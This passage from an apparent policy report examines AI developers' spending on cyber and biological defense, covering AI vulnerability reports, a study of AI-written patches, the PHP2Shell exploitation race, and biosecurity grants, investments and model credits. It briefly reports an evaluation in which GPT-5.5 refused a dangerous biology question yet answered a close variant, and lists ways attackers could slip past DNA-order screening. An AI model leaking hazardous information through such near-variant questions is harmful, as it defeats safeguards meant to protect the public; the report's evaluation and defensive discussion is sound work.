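Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, correctly argues that Anthropic is solving its own problem by passing the checking on to maintainers. But joining is voluntary, and a project can pause the reports or leave. An unreviewed finding starts a 90-day countdown to publication only if Anthropic later validates the flaw. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service is therefore least suited to the projects with the least time, which may also have the most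 unfixed flaws.

Duplicates have added to the load. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. The November dashboard listed 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. So roughly a third of the original reports may have been duplicates or later withdrawn, and maintainers might have spent time on them before anyone noticed.

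### Patches written by AI

Tests by Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password, which makes a password manager, suggest that having models write patches as well would help time-pressed maintainers less than it might seem. They tried OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome, whose official fixes changed several parts of the code.

Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw. The researchers used nine different prompts, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the right fix, and three ways of working. In one the model wrote a patch in a single attempt, in another it could test and revise the patch, and in the third it explored the code freely. They discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel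 vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%, but accurate guidance raised the actual rate only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code instead of removing the code itself. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered out certain characters before they reached an unsafe component. The proper fix was to replace the component, since an attacker might find another input that got through.

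An attempt cost $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's, or about $10 for each good patch at the average success rate of one in four. Somebody still has to work out which patches are good, and the study did not estimate the cost of that work.

The researchers had chosen difficult flaws, and success varied widely among the six. The grading is also uncertain because the models did most of it. Each model graded its own patches and the other's, and the researchers averaged the grades and reviewed disagreements. After publication, 1Password acknowledged criticism that its settings may have limited the tools. Anthropic told the researchers that models should verify patches by running the software, not just reading the code, and that experts should still make the final check.

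### The race to patch PHP

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, showed how little time defenders can have. Together they let an attacker run code on a server without a password. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several PHP bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem. In 2026 the security group Calif, with some help from AI, turned the bugs into a working attack and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

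The news leaked before the fix was ready:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| October 20 | Decoy servers belonging to the security company OffSeq receive a suspicious request, about 16 hours before the fix |
| October 21 | PHP releases the fix, and widespread attempts begin soon afterward |

These dates come from Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Attackers therefore started four days before most defenders could do anything, and publishing the fix made the problem more urgent for everyone who had not installed it.

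Installing the update was not simple. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Many servers also ran outdated versions. The flaws went back to version 5.4, but OffSeq lists new releases only for 8.2 and later, and source code patches for 7.4 to 8.1. Anyone running an older version had to upgrade first, which can break a website.

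In *PHP2Shell explained*, Kerner (2026) describes mass patching around the world, and by October 30 Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacked websites. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The evidence doesn't show whether rapid patching prevented the damage or the attack was harder to use than people feared. OffSeq saw attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first two days, but its decoys were too simple for an attack to succeed, so they couldn't show how often attacks worked elsewhere.

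The PHP case makes the queue of unpatched flaws look more dangerous. PHP's maintainers, like curl's today, put serious problems ahead of bugs that nobody could exploit. That is sensible when time is short, but an old bug can become exploitable when a better model comes out, even if the software hasn't changed. The case also suggests that the 36 ordinary bugs in curl were worth reporting, even if they weren't urgent.

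PHP also drew worldwide attention. Most patches get no news coverage, and people install them more slowly. Research by the credit-rating company Moody's, covered in the same magazine as Poireault's report, found that vulnerabilities attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch.

### What would speed up the fixes, and who pays

Some improvements would require no extra work from maintainers. Companies that search for flaws can remove duplicates before sending reports, explain each flaw in a short paragraph, and include a program that demonstrates it. Stenberg asks for most of this in his advice to people who report flaws, and notes that maintainers have to build the demonstration themselves if the report lacks one. The company running the search would pay for this work, which AI developers can easily afford.

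Paid time for maintainers is harder to get. Anthropic has a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort through reports, but most of its announced support is in credits, including the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which is meant partly for patching. Credits pay for draft patches, but maintainers already have more to review than they can manage.

Designs that prevent flaws would help most in the long run, because nobody has to report or patch a flaw that can't occur. They take years, and their benefit varies by project. The best-known example is a memory-safe programming language such as Rust, which prevents errors like use-after-free. Stenberg calculates that such a language would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed so far in 2026, and he doesn't think a rewrite is worth it.

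Almost none of the announced money goes to installing fixes. Anthropic advises developers to make updates easier to install and organizations to test and deploy them faster, but each organization has to find its own staff for this work, and small ones often lack them. If a supplier no longer updates a water utility's equipment, a free scan of the equipment's software will not protect the utility.

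## Biosecurity grants, investments and model access

A software company can copy a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but protecting people from a pathogen requires making and delivering laboratory supplies, respirators and vaccines. AI developers have contributed to this work by giving grants, investing in startups and providing free use of their models. Unlike a grant, an investment gives the developer shares that it may later sell at a profit.

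### The layers of biological defense

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually needs made-to-order DNA. Before filling an order, a DNA synthesis company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening is the earliest of four main layers of defense. An attacker may get past it by splitting an order among several companies, buying from one that doesn't screen, or altering the sequence until it no longer resembles a known threat.

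The next layer is outbreak detection. Doctors eventually notice an unusual disease, but a virus that takes weeks to cause symptoms could infect many people first. Laboratories can look for it earlier in wastewater or in nasal swabs from the public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds such a system, points out that detection is worthwhile only if it leaves time to respond effectively.

Protective equipment and clean air reduce infections whatever the pathogen is. Respirators filter the air a person breathes, while ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in a room. These defenses can work from the first day of an outbreak if someone has already bought the equipment.

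Medical countermeasures are vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. New ones usually arrive after other defenses, because researchers have to identify the pathogen, develop a product and test it before anyone can mass-produce it.

In the essay on resilience that he wrote for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba gives priority to defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. His plan covers all four layers, including limits on attackers' access to equipment and materials. The main contributions that developers have announced are less evenly spread:

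| Contribution | Form | Amount | Layer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation to SecureBio | Grant | $17.2 million | Detection | Expanding a system that already runs |
| OpenAI in Valthos, a startup | Shares | Part of $30 million | Biosecurity software, which could serve several layers | Funded in 2025 |
| OpenAI in Red Queen Bio, a startup | Shares | Part of $15 million | Countermeasures | Funded in 2025 |
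| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program | Free model access | No value published | Screening, detection and countermeasures | Partners are using the model |
| OpenAI to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab | Computing and model credits | £100 million | Detection and countermeasures | Announced in October 2026 |
| Anthropic to the same lab | Model credits, access and technical support | Up to £100 million | Detection and countermeasures | Announced in October 2026 |

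None of these is mainly for protective equipment or clean air, though some of the Foundation's unpublished grants may be. Free use of a model also helps least in this layer, because a hospital without respirators needs someone to buy them.

### From a $25 billion pledge to grants

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. The nonprofit that controls it, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, promised what it called an initial $25 billion for health research and AI resilience. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. The Foundation also didn't divide the sum between the two areas, so outsiders can't tell how much is for resilience.

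The Foundation had little recent experience making grants. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of this came from one fund for community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* puts that fund's first round at $40.5 million, which leaves at most roughly $1 million for everything else, including biosecurity.

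In March 2026, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. Some of that money counts toward the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would double-count it. Taylor listed biosecurity as one of the resilience program's three initial concerns, alongside children and the safety of AI models. The program had a fourth area, cybersecurity, by June, when Zaremba reported that more than $130 million in resilience grants were close to final.

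The table below combines figures for 2026 from Zaremba, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

| Month | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April | Disease research, beginning with Alzheimer's | $100 million |
| June | AI resilience, in all four areas | More than $130 million, not yet final |
| September | Scientific data for health research | More than $125 million |
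| October | Community nonprofits | $50 million |

These add up to at least $405 million, and the full total is larger. In the eight months to early December, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Times article. So the Foundation appears to have met its target for the year several months early, at least in grants approved.

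The pace is still slow compared with the pledge. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to reach $25 billion, and longer if jobs and community grants don't count toward the total. The Foundation could speed up, since it hired most of its senior staff only in 2026.

It is much harder to tell how much has gone to biosecurity, because the reported $1 billion has no breakdown by program. The $17.2 million for SecureBio, 1.7% of the total approved, appears to be the only biosecurity grant with a published recipient and amount. The true share is probably higher, because the June package presumably included other biosecurity grants. But that entire package, which covered four areas, was only 13% of the $1 billion.

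Health research has received more. One of the September grants went to the University of North Carolina for data that could improve personalized cancer vaccines. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) puts the grant at $40 million, more than twice the size of SecureBio's. Cancer research is a good use of charitable money, but it doesn't count as defense against engineered pandemics, even though one pledge covers both.

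OpenAI the company has made at least one biosecurity grant, to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The grant was meant to improve monitoring of attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had committed $1 million to a group of grants that included this one, and that NTI's share was unclear.

### The Foundation's stake in OpenAI

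Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. After the restructuring it owned 26% of the company, a stake 112.ua valued at about $130 billion. (The Next Web gives $130 billion as the value of the whole company, but other coverage at the time valued OpenAI at $500 billion, 26% of which is $130 billion.) The Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025 lists $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. That total of $167 billion makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to an article that Slashdot quotes. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

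To fund laboratories, the Foundation has to turn some of its OpenAI shares into cash, for example by selling them or borrowing against them. The $25 billion pledge equals about 15% of its holdings at their 2025 value, so the Foundation can afford it unless OpenAI's value collapses. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. But it is not legally a private foundation, so its directors largely decide how fast it spends.

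Those directors are nearly the same people who sit on the company's board, so they decide how much to spend on protecting society from AI while overseeing a business that develops it. The Foundation also becomes richer when OpenAI does well. This gives it a financial reason, which a donor with no stake in the company would lack, to avoid funding research that might make OpenAI's products look dangerous or delay their release. It may never act on that reason. But its control of OpenAI also gives it a power that no other charity has to press the company to be more careful.

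### How sequencing can find an unknown pathogen

Most laboratory tests for infection look for a target chosen in advance. A PCR test for influenza, for example, copies a particular stretch of the influenza virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. If the sample contains a different virus, the test is negative. An attacker could design a pathogen that matches none of the targets on public health agencies' lists.

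Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading whatever genetic material is in a sample. It works roughly as follows:

1. Staff collect wastewater or nasal swabs and send them to a laboratory.
2. The laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA and prepares the fragments for a sequencing machine, a step called library preparation.
3. The machine reads a short stretch from each end of a fragment. The two results together are called a read pair.
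4. Software compares the read pairs with known genomes and flags anything suspicious.
5. Analysts decide whether a flag is a false alarm or needs a response. SecureBio uses an AI system to help with this.

A fragment might be suspicious because one end matches a known virus and the other matches something unrelated, which could mean someone joined the two in a laboratory. An unfamiliar sequence might also appear in more samples each week, as it would if an infection were spreading. Neither sign proves an attack, because viruses exchange genetic material naturally and harmless microbes can also become more common.

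A new virus is hard to detect in sewage mainly because sewage contains genetic material from people, food, bacteria and much else, and the virus may account for a tiny fraction of it. If one read pair in ten billion comes from the virus, a system that reads one billion pairs a week would probably miss it, while one that reads 80 billion would find about eight viral pairs. Looking for rare viruses therefore requires a lot of sequencing, and the materials are expensive.

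### What the SecureBio grant adds

SecureBio had a working system before the grant. With money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, and other donors, it had worked with partners to expand wastewater sequencing, added nasal swabs and tested software for spotting engineered sequences. OpenAI's Foundation can't take credit for those results. Its $17.2 million pays for the next stage, which SecureBio plans to complete within a year:

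- Reduce the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from 14 days to three.
- Raise average sequencing to 80 billion read pairs a week.
- Extend the nasal swab program to three more cities.

If infections doubled every four days, they would grow almost sevenfold in the eleven days saved by faster results, so health officials could act when about one-seventh as many people had caught the disease. But the three days begin only when someone collects the sample. A virus could spread for weeks before enough of it reached a swab or a sewer for the system to detect.

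SecureBio expects most of the time savings to come from better organization rather than new science. It plans to transport samples faster, automate library preparation, process more batches in parallel, and use extra computing power when a large batch of data arrives. That makes the target more believable, but the group hasn't yet shown that it can meet the target.

The increase in sequencing is the clearest case of the money paying for something that would not otherwise have happened. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but was handling far fewer because it couldn't afford enough flow cells (the disposable devices on which the machines read DNA) and other supplies. The equipment and staff were ready, so money for supplies could increase sequencing almost immediately. Model credits would not have helped, because a language model alone cannot sequence a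 nasal swab.

Some of the grant pays for finding weaknesses in the system. SecureBio will check its whole process, from sample to result, to make sure it doesn't consistently miss whole classes of virus. Its staff and outside consultants will also act as attackers and look for ways to avoid detection. This matters because someone who can engineer a pathogen might also read about how the detection system works.

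Even if everything goes to plan, the system will cover only part of the population. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would take "significantly more money and effort", and it hopes a successful demonstration will show governments and donors what a larger system would cost and achieve. The grant also does little against threats that don't spread from person to person. Anthrax released in a building could make everyone there ill without starting an outbreak that sewage monitoring could catch early. For a contagious disease, an alert protects people only if officials trust it and have respirators, tests and a plan ready.

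### SecureBio as a judge of OpenAI's models

SecureBio also evaluates how much AI models could help someone create a biological weapon. It tests OpenAI's models, among others, so the grant created a conflict of interest.

SecureBio has several safeguards against this. Its AI team, which does the evaluations, and its detection team have separate leadership, budgets and goals. SecureBio can spend the grant only on detection, and the terms place no limits on what anyone in the organization may research, publish or say. The Foundation accepted these principles.

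The best evidence that the arrangement works comes from April 2026, when the AI team evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while the Foundation was still deciding whether to approve the grant. The evaluators published several criticisms, including that on some tests the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one, giving away much of the same information. An organization trying to please a donor could have softened this criticism or left it out.

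This is only one case, and the harder test may come later, because SecureBio wants to build a much larger system and the Foundation is one of the few donors that could easily pay for it. Even if nobody asked for a favorable evaluation, the evaluators could gradually become more generous without noticing. Separate budgets don't fully prevent this, because both teams belong to the same organization and share its reputation.

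OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, as AI companies often do when outsiders test their models. This is a more direct conflict of interest than the grant, since the money goes to the people doing the testing. SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models and receives donations from Anthropic employees. Refusing the Foundation's money would therefore have left most of the problem unsolved. Publishing full results helps more, because other evaluators can then test the same model and compare their findings. Such grants could also reduce the pressure on OpenAI to improve its own safeguards, even if SecureBio's evaluators were completely impartial.

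### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that it is better than OpenAI's regular models at reasoning about molecules, proteins, genes and the biology of disease. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a program to give vetted developers and US government partners access for defensive work, with OpenAI covering the cost.

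Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated groups can apply, as can small and midsized companies whose work has a clear public benefit. OpenAI is looking for projects that use the model to speed up or expand defensive research, for example by reviewing scientific papers, designing experiments, combining data from different sources or running simulations. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccine development.

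Two other early users, SecureDNA and Fourth Eon, are applying the model to DNA screening. Ordinary screening checks orders for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it can miss a gene that looks different but produces a protein with the same effect. A model that can analyze what a protein does might help a screener recognize such an order. It might also flag harmless research, which a person would then have to check.

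The program has so far produced partnerships and permission to use the model, and there is little public evidence about what people have achieved with it. For screening, a useful measure would be the number of dangerous test orders that SecureDNA catches with the model and misses without it. For vaccines, it would be how much time the model saves between identifying a pathogen and beginning a trial. Laboratory work, safety testing and manufacturing would still take time, even if the model speeds up reading and planning.

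As with Project Glasswing, the program also introduces potential customers to a paid product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), the company made the model available to eligible organizations worldwide in September and set prices that took effect on October 5. Outsiders could use those prices to estimate the value of the biodefense partners' free access, but they would also need to know how much the partners use the model, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have published.

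OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to users it has vetted, as it does with its most capable cybersecurity models. For a newer version, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes tests of how well the model solves virology problems and what it knows about biological risks. It also describes safeguards based on how much OpenAI trusts the user.

### Investments in biodefense startups

OpenAI has bought shares in at least two biodefense companies. In October 2025 it backed Valthos, a New York company that makes biosecurity software. The next month it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025).

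*OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025) reports that Red Queen Bio plans to combine computer models with lab experiments to find biological weaknesses an attacker might exploit, and to design countermeasures. Co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi said AI's biological abilities had advanced faster than the company's founders expected. He wants defenses to improve at least as quickly as the means of attack.

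The same article says that Valthos had raised $30 million from all its investors. The two startups' combined $45 million is therefore the most OpenAI could have contributed to these funding rounds, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its share of either. Whatever it contributed was an investment rather than a donation, because OpenAI now owns part of each company and could profit if they succeed.

That doesn't make the investments less useful. A successful company can cover its costs from sales and attract other investors, while a nonprofit may have to find new donors every year. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that the company wanted to increase "overall resilience" and might invest in other startups with similar aims.

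However, investment suits some defenses better than others. Few private customers will pay for a treatment against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, so a company like Red Queen Bio will probably depend on governments to buy its products. If governments don't buy them, the company may have to turn to more profitable medicines. A stockpile of respirators is an even worse investment, since it earns nothing in the years when nobody needs it. Governments or donors have to fund such defenses.

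OpenAI's position as an investor is also awkward, because more capable AI models may increase demand for biodefense, and OpenAI could then earn money from both the models and protection against their misuse. The sums are far too small to influence a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, but they are better described as investments that may benefit the public than as money OpenAI has given up.

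### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest announced contributions from AI companies to biosecurity are in Britain. On October 24, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* described a new nonprofit with up to £300 million in support. Only £100 million of this is government funding. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

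Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and "look to provide" access to its Gemini models and specialized science models. The announcement does not give a monetary value for this help. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its biology models and expertise. Microsoft is not among the named partners.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies' contribution includes no cash. The lab therefore has to pay for staff, buildings, experiments and supplies from the government's £100 million, or find other donors. The government hopes to attract philanthropic funding later.

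The lab has twice as much in credits and other help as it has in cash, and whether it can use that help well depends on what it does. Designing vaccines on computers can use a great deal of computing power, and Anthropic's technical staff could save the lab from hiring its own AI specialists. Credits and staff time may help less with detection, since SecureBio's experience shows that a laboratory can have idle capacity simply because it can't afford supplies. Even in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams left most of their model budget unspent. If something similar happens in Britain, a large part of the £200 million could go unused without anyone breaking a promise.

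Some of the access might also have been available anyway. Rosalind Biodefense already offered free use of GPT-Rosalind to nonprofits and government-affiliated groups, and the new lab seems to qualify. OpenAI's £100 million probably provides much more access than an ordinary applicant would get, but the announcement doesn't separate the extra from the ordinary amount.

The lab is still a plan and has no results yet. Stan noted that the government had not named a director, a location or a starting date, or said over how many years it would spend the £100 million. The lab's first two tasks will be to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

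Its connections to public bodies may be as valuable as the credits. The UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory are part of the wider initiative, and the medicines regulator will work with the lab on preparing for emergencies and on how to regulate medicines designed with AI. A nonprofit can design a vaccine or develop a faster way to detect a virus, but it needs a regulator to approve the vaccine and a health service to use the detection method.

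## How the spending compares with the size of the task

Companies often announce the same money more than once, so adding up their press releases overstates the total. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's plan to invest at least $1 billion in a year overlaps with its $25 billion pledge. Zaremba puts both figures in one footnote, where they look like separate sums. Taylor says the $1 billion also covers jobs and community programs, which fall outside the larger pledge. If those came to $200 million, the two pledges would add up to $25.2 billion rather than $26 billion.

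Smaller amounts can also be counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation gave community groups $40.5 million and then $9.5 million from one fund, and committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026. In October it awarded $50 million to community nonprofits, presumably from that second commitment. Adding up every announcement would give $150 million, although the foundation has promised only $100 million through the fund.

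OpenAI's largest cybersecurity pledge is hard to compare with the size of the task for a different reason, which is that it is unclear what the total covers. In September 2026 the company committed $1 billion to help defenders of essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Daybreak is its line of cybersecurity models and products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that American operators come first and other countries later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, describes the whole sum as AI credits, but OpenAI also lists training, technical support and partnerships under the same total. OpenAI says the American part brings together all its existing work there, so the $1 billion may include the $10 million in credits it announced in February.

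The table below counts each sum once where the overlap is clear and gives a range where it isn't. It leaves out government money and converts currencies at assumed rates of $1.08 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound.

| Program | Cash | Credits at face value | Shares bought | Pledges with no breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 election programs | $2–29 million | | | |
| AI Cyber Challenge | | $1–4 million | | |
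| Open-source grants and Project Glasswing | $14–16.5 million | Up to $100 million | | |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | | $35 million | | |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity grants | $0–1 million | $10 million | | |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | | | | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $17–147 million | | | $25 billion, including health research |
| OpenAI's grants to NTI and others | Up to $1 million | | | |
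| Valthos and Red Queen Bio | | | Up to $45 million | |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | | Up to $260 million | | |
| **Range** | **$33–195 million** | **Up to about $410 million** | **Up to $45 million** | **Not added** |

The low figure for cash includes only grants with a known amount and a clearly defensive purpose. The high figure adds Google's spending on media literacy, treats all of Anthropic's $4 million in donations as new money, and counts the OpenAI Foundation's whole $130 million resilience package on top of its grant to SecureBio. Counting the whole package is generous, because it also covers research on children and on the safety of AI models. But cash spending could exceed $195 million, because the Foundation has not published how much of the $1 billion it approved in 2026 went to resilience.

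The figure for OpenAI's first cybersecurity program is a range because some of the support may not have been cash. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* lists $1 million in grants but says OpenAI accepts applications for "funding or other support". The credits column leaves out free use of GPT-Rosalind and free subscriptions for maintainers because neither has a published total.

### What a credit costs the donor

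Credits are the largest column apart from the pledges. Their cost to the donor is:

cost = face value × share used × (serving cost ÷ list price)

Serving cost is what the company spends to run the model for a customer. Suppose a company gives away a $100 credit, the recipient uses half of it, and the company spends 40 cents to provide each dollar of service at list price. The gift costs the company $20.

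Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost $25 per million, and output tokens, which it writes, cost $125 per million, so the credits could buy at most 4 trillion input tokens or 0.8 trillion output tokens. A search for flaws involves far more reading than writing. If nine tokens in ten are input, the average price is $35 per million and the full $100 million buys about 2.9 trillion tokens. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (PitchBook, 2026) gives a rate of three to four characters per token. At that rate, 2.9 trillion tokens is very roughly 290 billion short lines of code, although a model may read the same lines many times.

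Anthropic has not published what share of the credits Glasswing's partners used. Teams in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge used about 23% of their model budget, so 25% is a reasonable low assumption. Glasswing's partners reported so many flaws that the true share could easily be 100%.

Serving costs are also uncertain, but two estimates help narrow the range. According to the economist Brad DeLong, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from about 38% to over 70% within a year, which would put serving costs below 30% of revenue. PitchBook (2026) inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter of 2026, which would put them at about 56%.

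Anthropic's stock market filing suggests that PitchBook's cost estimate may be too high. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure, including training new models. That spending was therefore 48% of revenue, and serving customers was only part of it. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, which puts the spending at 58% of revenue. The 58% figure is useful as a deliberately high assumption for the cost of serving customers.

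| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credits used | 25% | 60% | 100% |
| Serving cost ÷ list price | 30% | 45% | 58% |
| Cost to Anthropic of $100 million in credits | $7.5 million | $27 million | $58 million |

These ratios are for the whole company, and Mythos Preview may cost more or less to run, relative to its price, than Anthropic's other models. Large customers often pay less than list price, so costs are a larger share of revenue than of list price.

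However, free use of a model can cost a company more than the electricity and chips when it is short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the third quarter. According to its filing, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Each token for a Glasswing partner either used capacity that Anthropic could have sold or required it to buy more short-term computing. If paying customers would have bought every token at list price, Anthropic gave up the full $100 million in sales. PitchBook also reports that the cheapest models sell for less than they cost to serve, so credits for those models cost the donor more than their face value.

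The credits in the table cost the companies $31–238 million if the low and high ratios apply to all of them, though OpenAI's and Microsoft's true ratios could be quite different. With cash and shares, the total is between $64 million and about $480 million. Daybreak could raise the upper figure to almost $1.5 billion if OpenAI spends the full amount. Training and support staff would probably cost OpenAI close to their stated value.

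### What a credit is worth to the recipient

A credit may be worth much more to the recipient than it costs the donor. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so a hospital software company outside the program could not have bought the same help. And if one scan prevents an attack that would have closed several hospitals, that scan is worth far more than the price of its tokens.

A $10,000 credit for AI models may be worth much less than $10,000 to a maintainer who would never have spent that much on them. Cash could pay for whatever the project needs most, which for curl in October was people to read the reports it already had.

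Prices also fall quickly. Sacra reports that Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of Mythos Preview's original price. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, but Fable 5.1's safeguards make it less useful for security work. At those prices, the tokens that Glasswing's $100 million could buy in April would cost $40 million, so the face value of a credit depends partly on when the company announces it.

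### What the developers can afford

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is about $184 million a day. The Anthropic items in the table have a total face value of about $269 million, or a day and a half of revenue. The cash portion, $4 million, equals about half an hour of revenue.

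A company can give away much less than its revenue, because most of that revenue goes on costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, uses press reports of OpenAI's accounts to put the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. OpenAI therefore lost about $1.60 for every dollar it earned. But neither company is short of cash for things it considers essential. Anthropic could draw on $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan.

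By July 2026 the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $100 billion a year, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). The combined defense spending of all the developers, $64 million to $1.5 billion, is between 0.06% and 1.5% of that. These percentages slightly overstate what the two companies spent relative to their revenue, because the programs began as early as 2023 and include money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose revenue is not in the $100 billion.

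Spending on computing gives a better idea of the companies' priorities. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its computing contracts and leases in the year from September 30, and its commitments over the next two decades come to $895.4 billion. Its announced support for defense is about 0.4% of the $69.8 billion. The right amount of support depends on what more money would achieve, and that doesn't grow in proportion to computing spending. For example, spending ten times as much on computing would not create ten times as many flaws in curl. The percentage therefore doesn't show that the support is too small.

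The table may miss a good deal of money. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' donations to charity, 500 times the $4 million it gave for open-source security. Some of the donations may go to biosecurity groups (SecureBio already receives money from Anthropic employees), but outsiders can't tell how much.

Political spending is in some ways the fairest comparison, because it is also optional. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports rules on AI. That is five times its cash donations to open-source security. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors lighter regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Both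 figures predate most of the 2026 election campaign, so the final amounts are probably higher.

These comparisons show that the companies and their allies can find tens of millions of dollars in cash at short notice when they want to. They don't show that Anthropic cares more about politics than defense, since it has offered far more in credits for defense than it has given to political groups. Security researchers may use those credits, whereas political groups would have little use for them.

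### What existing defenses cost

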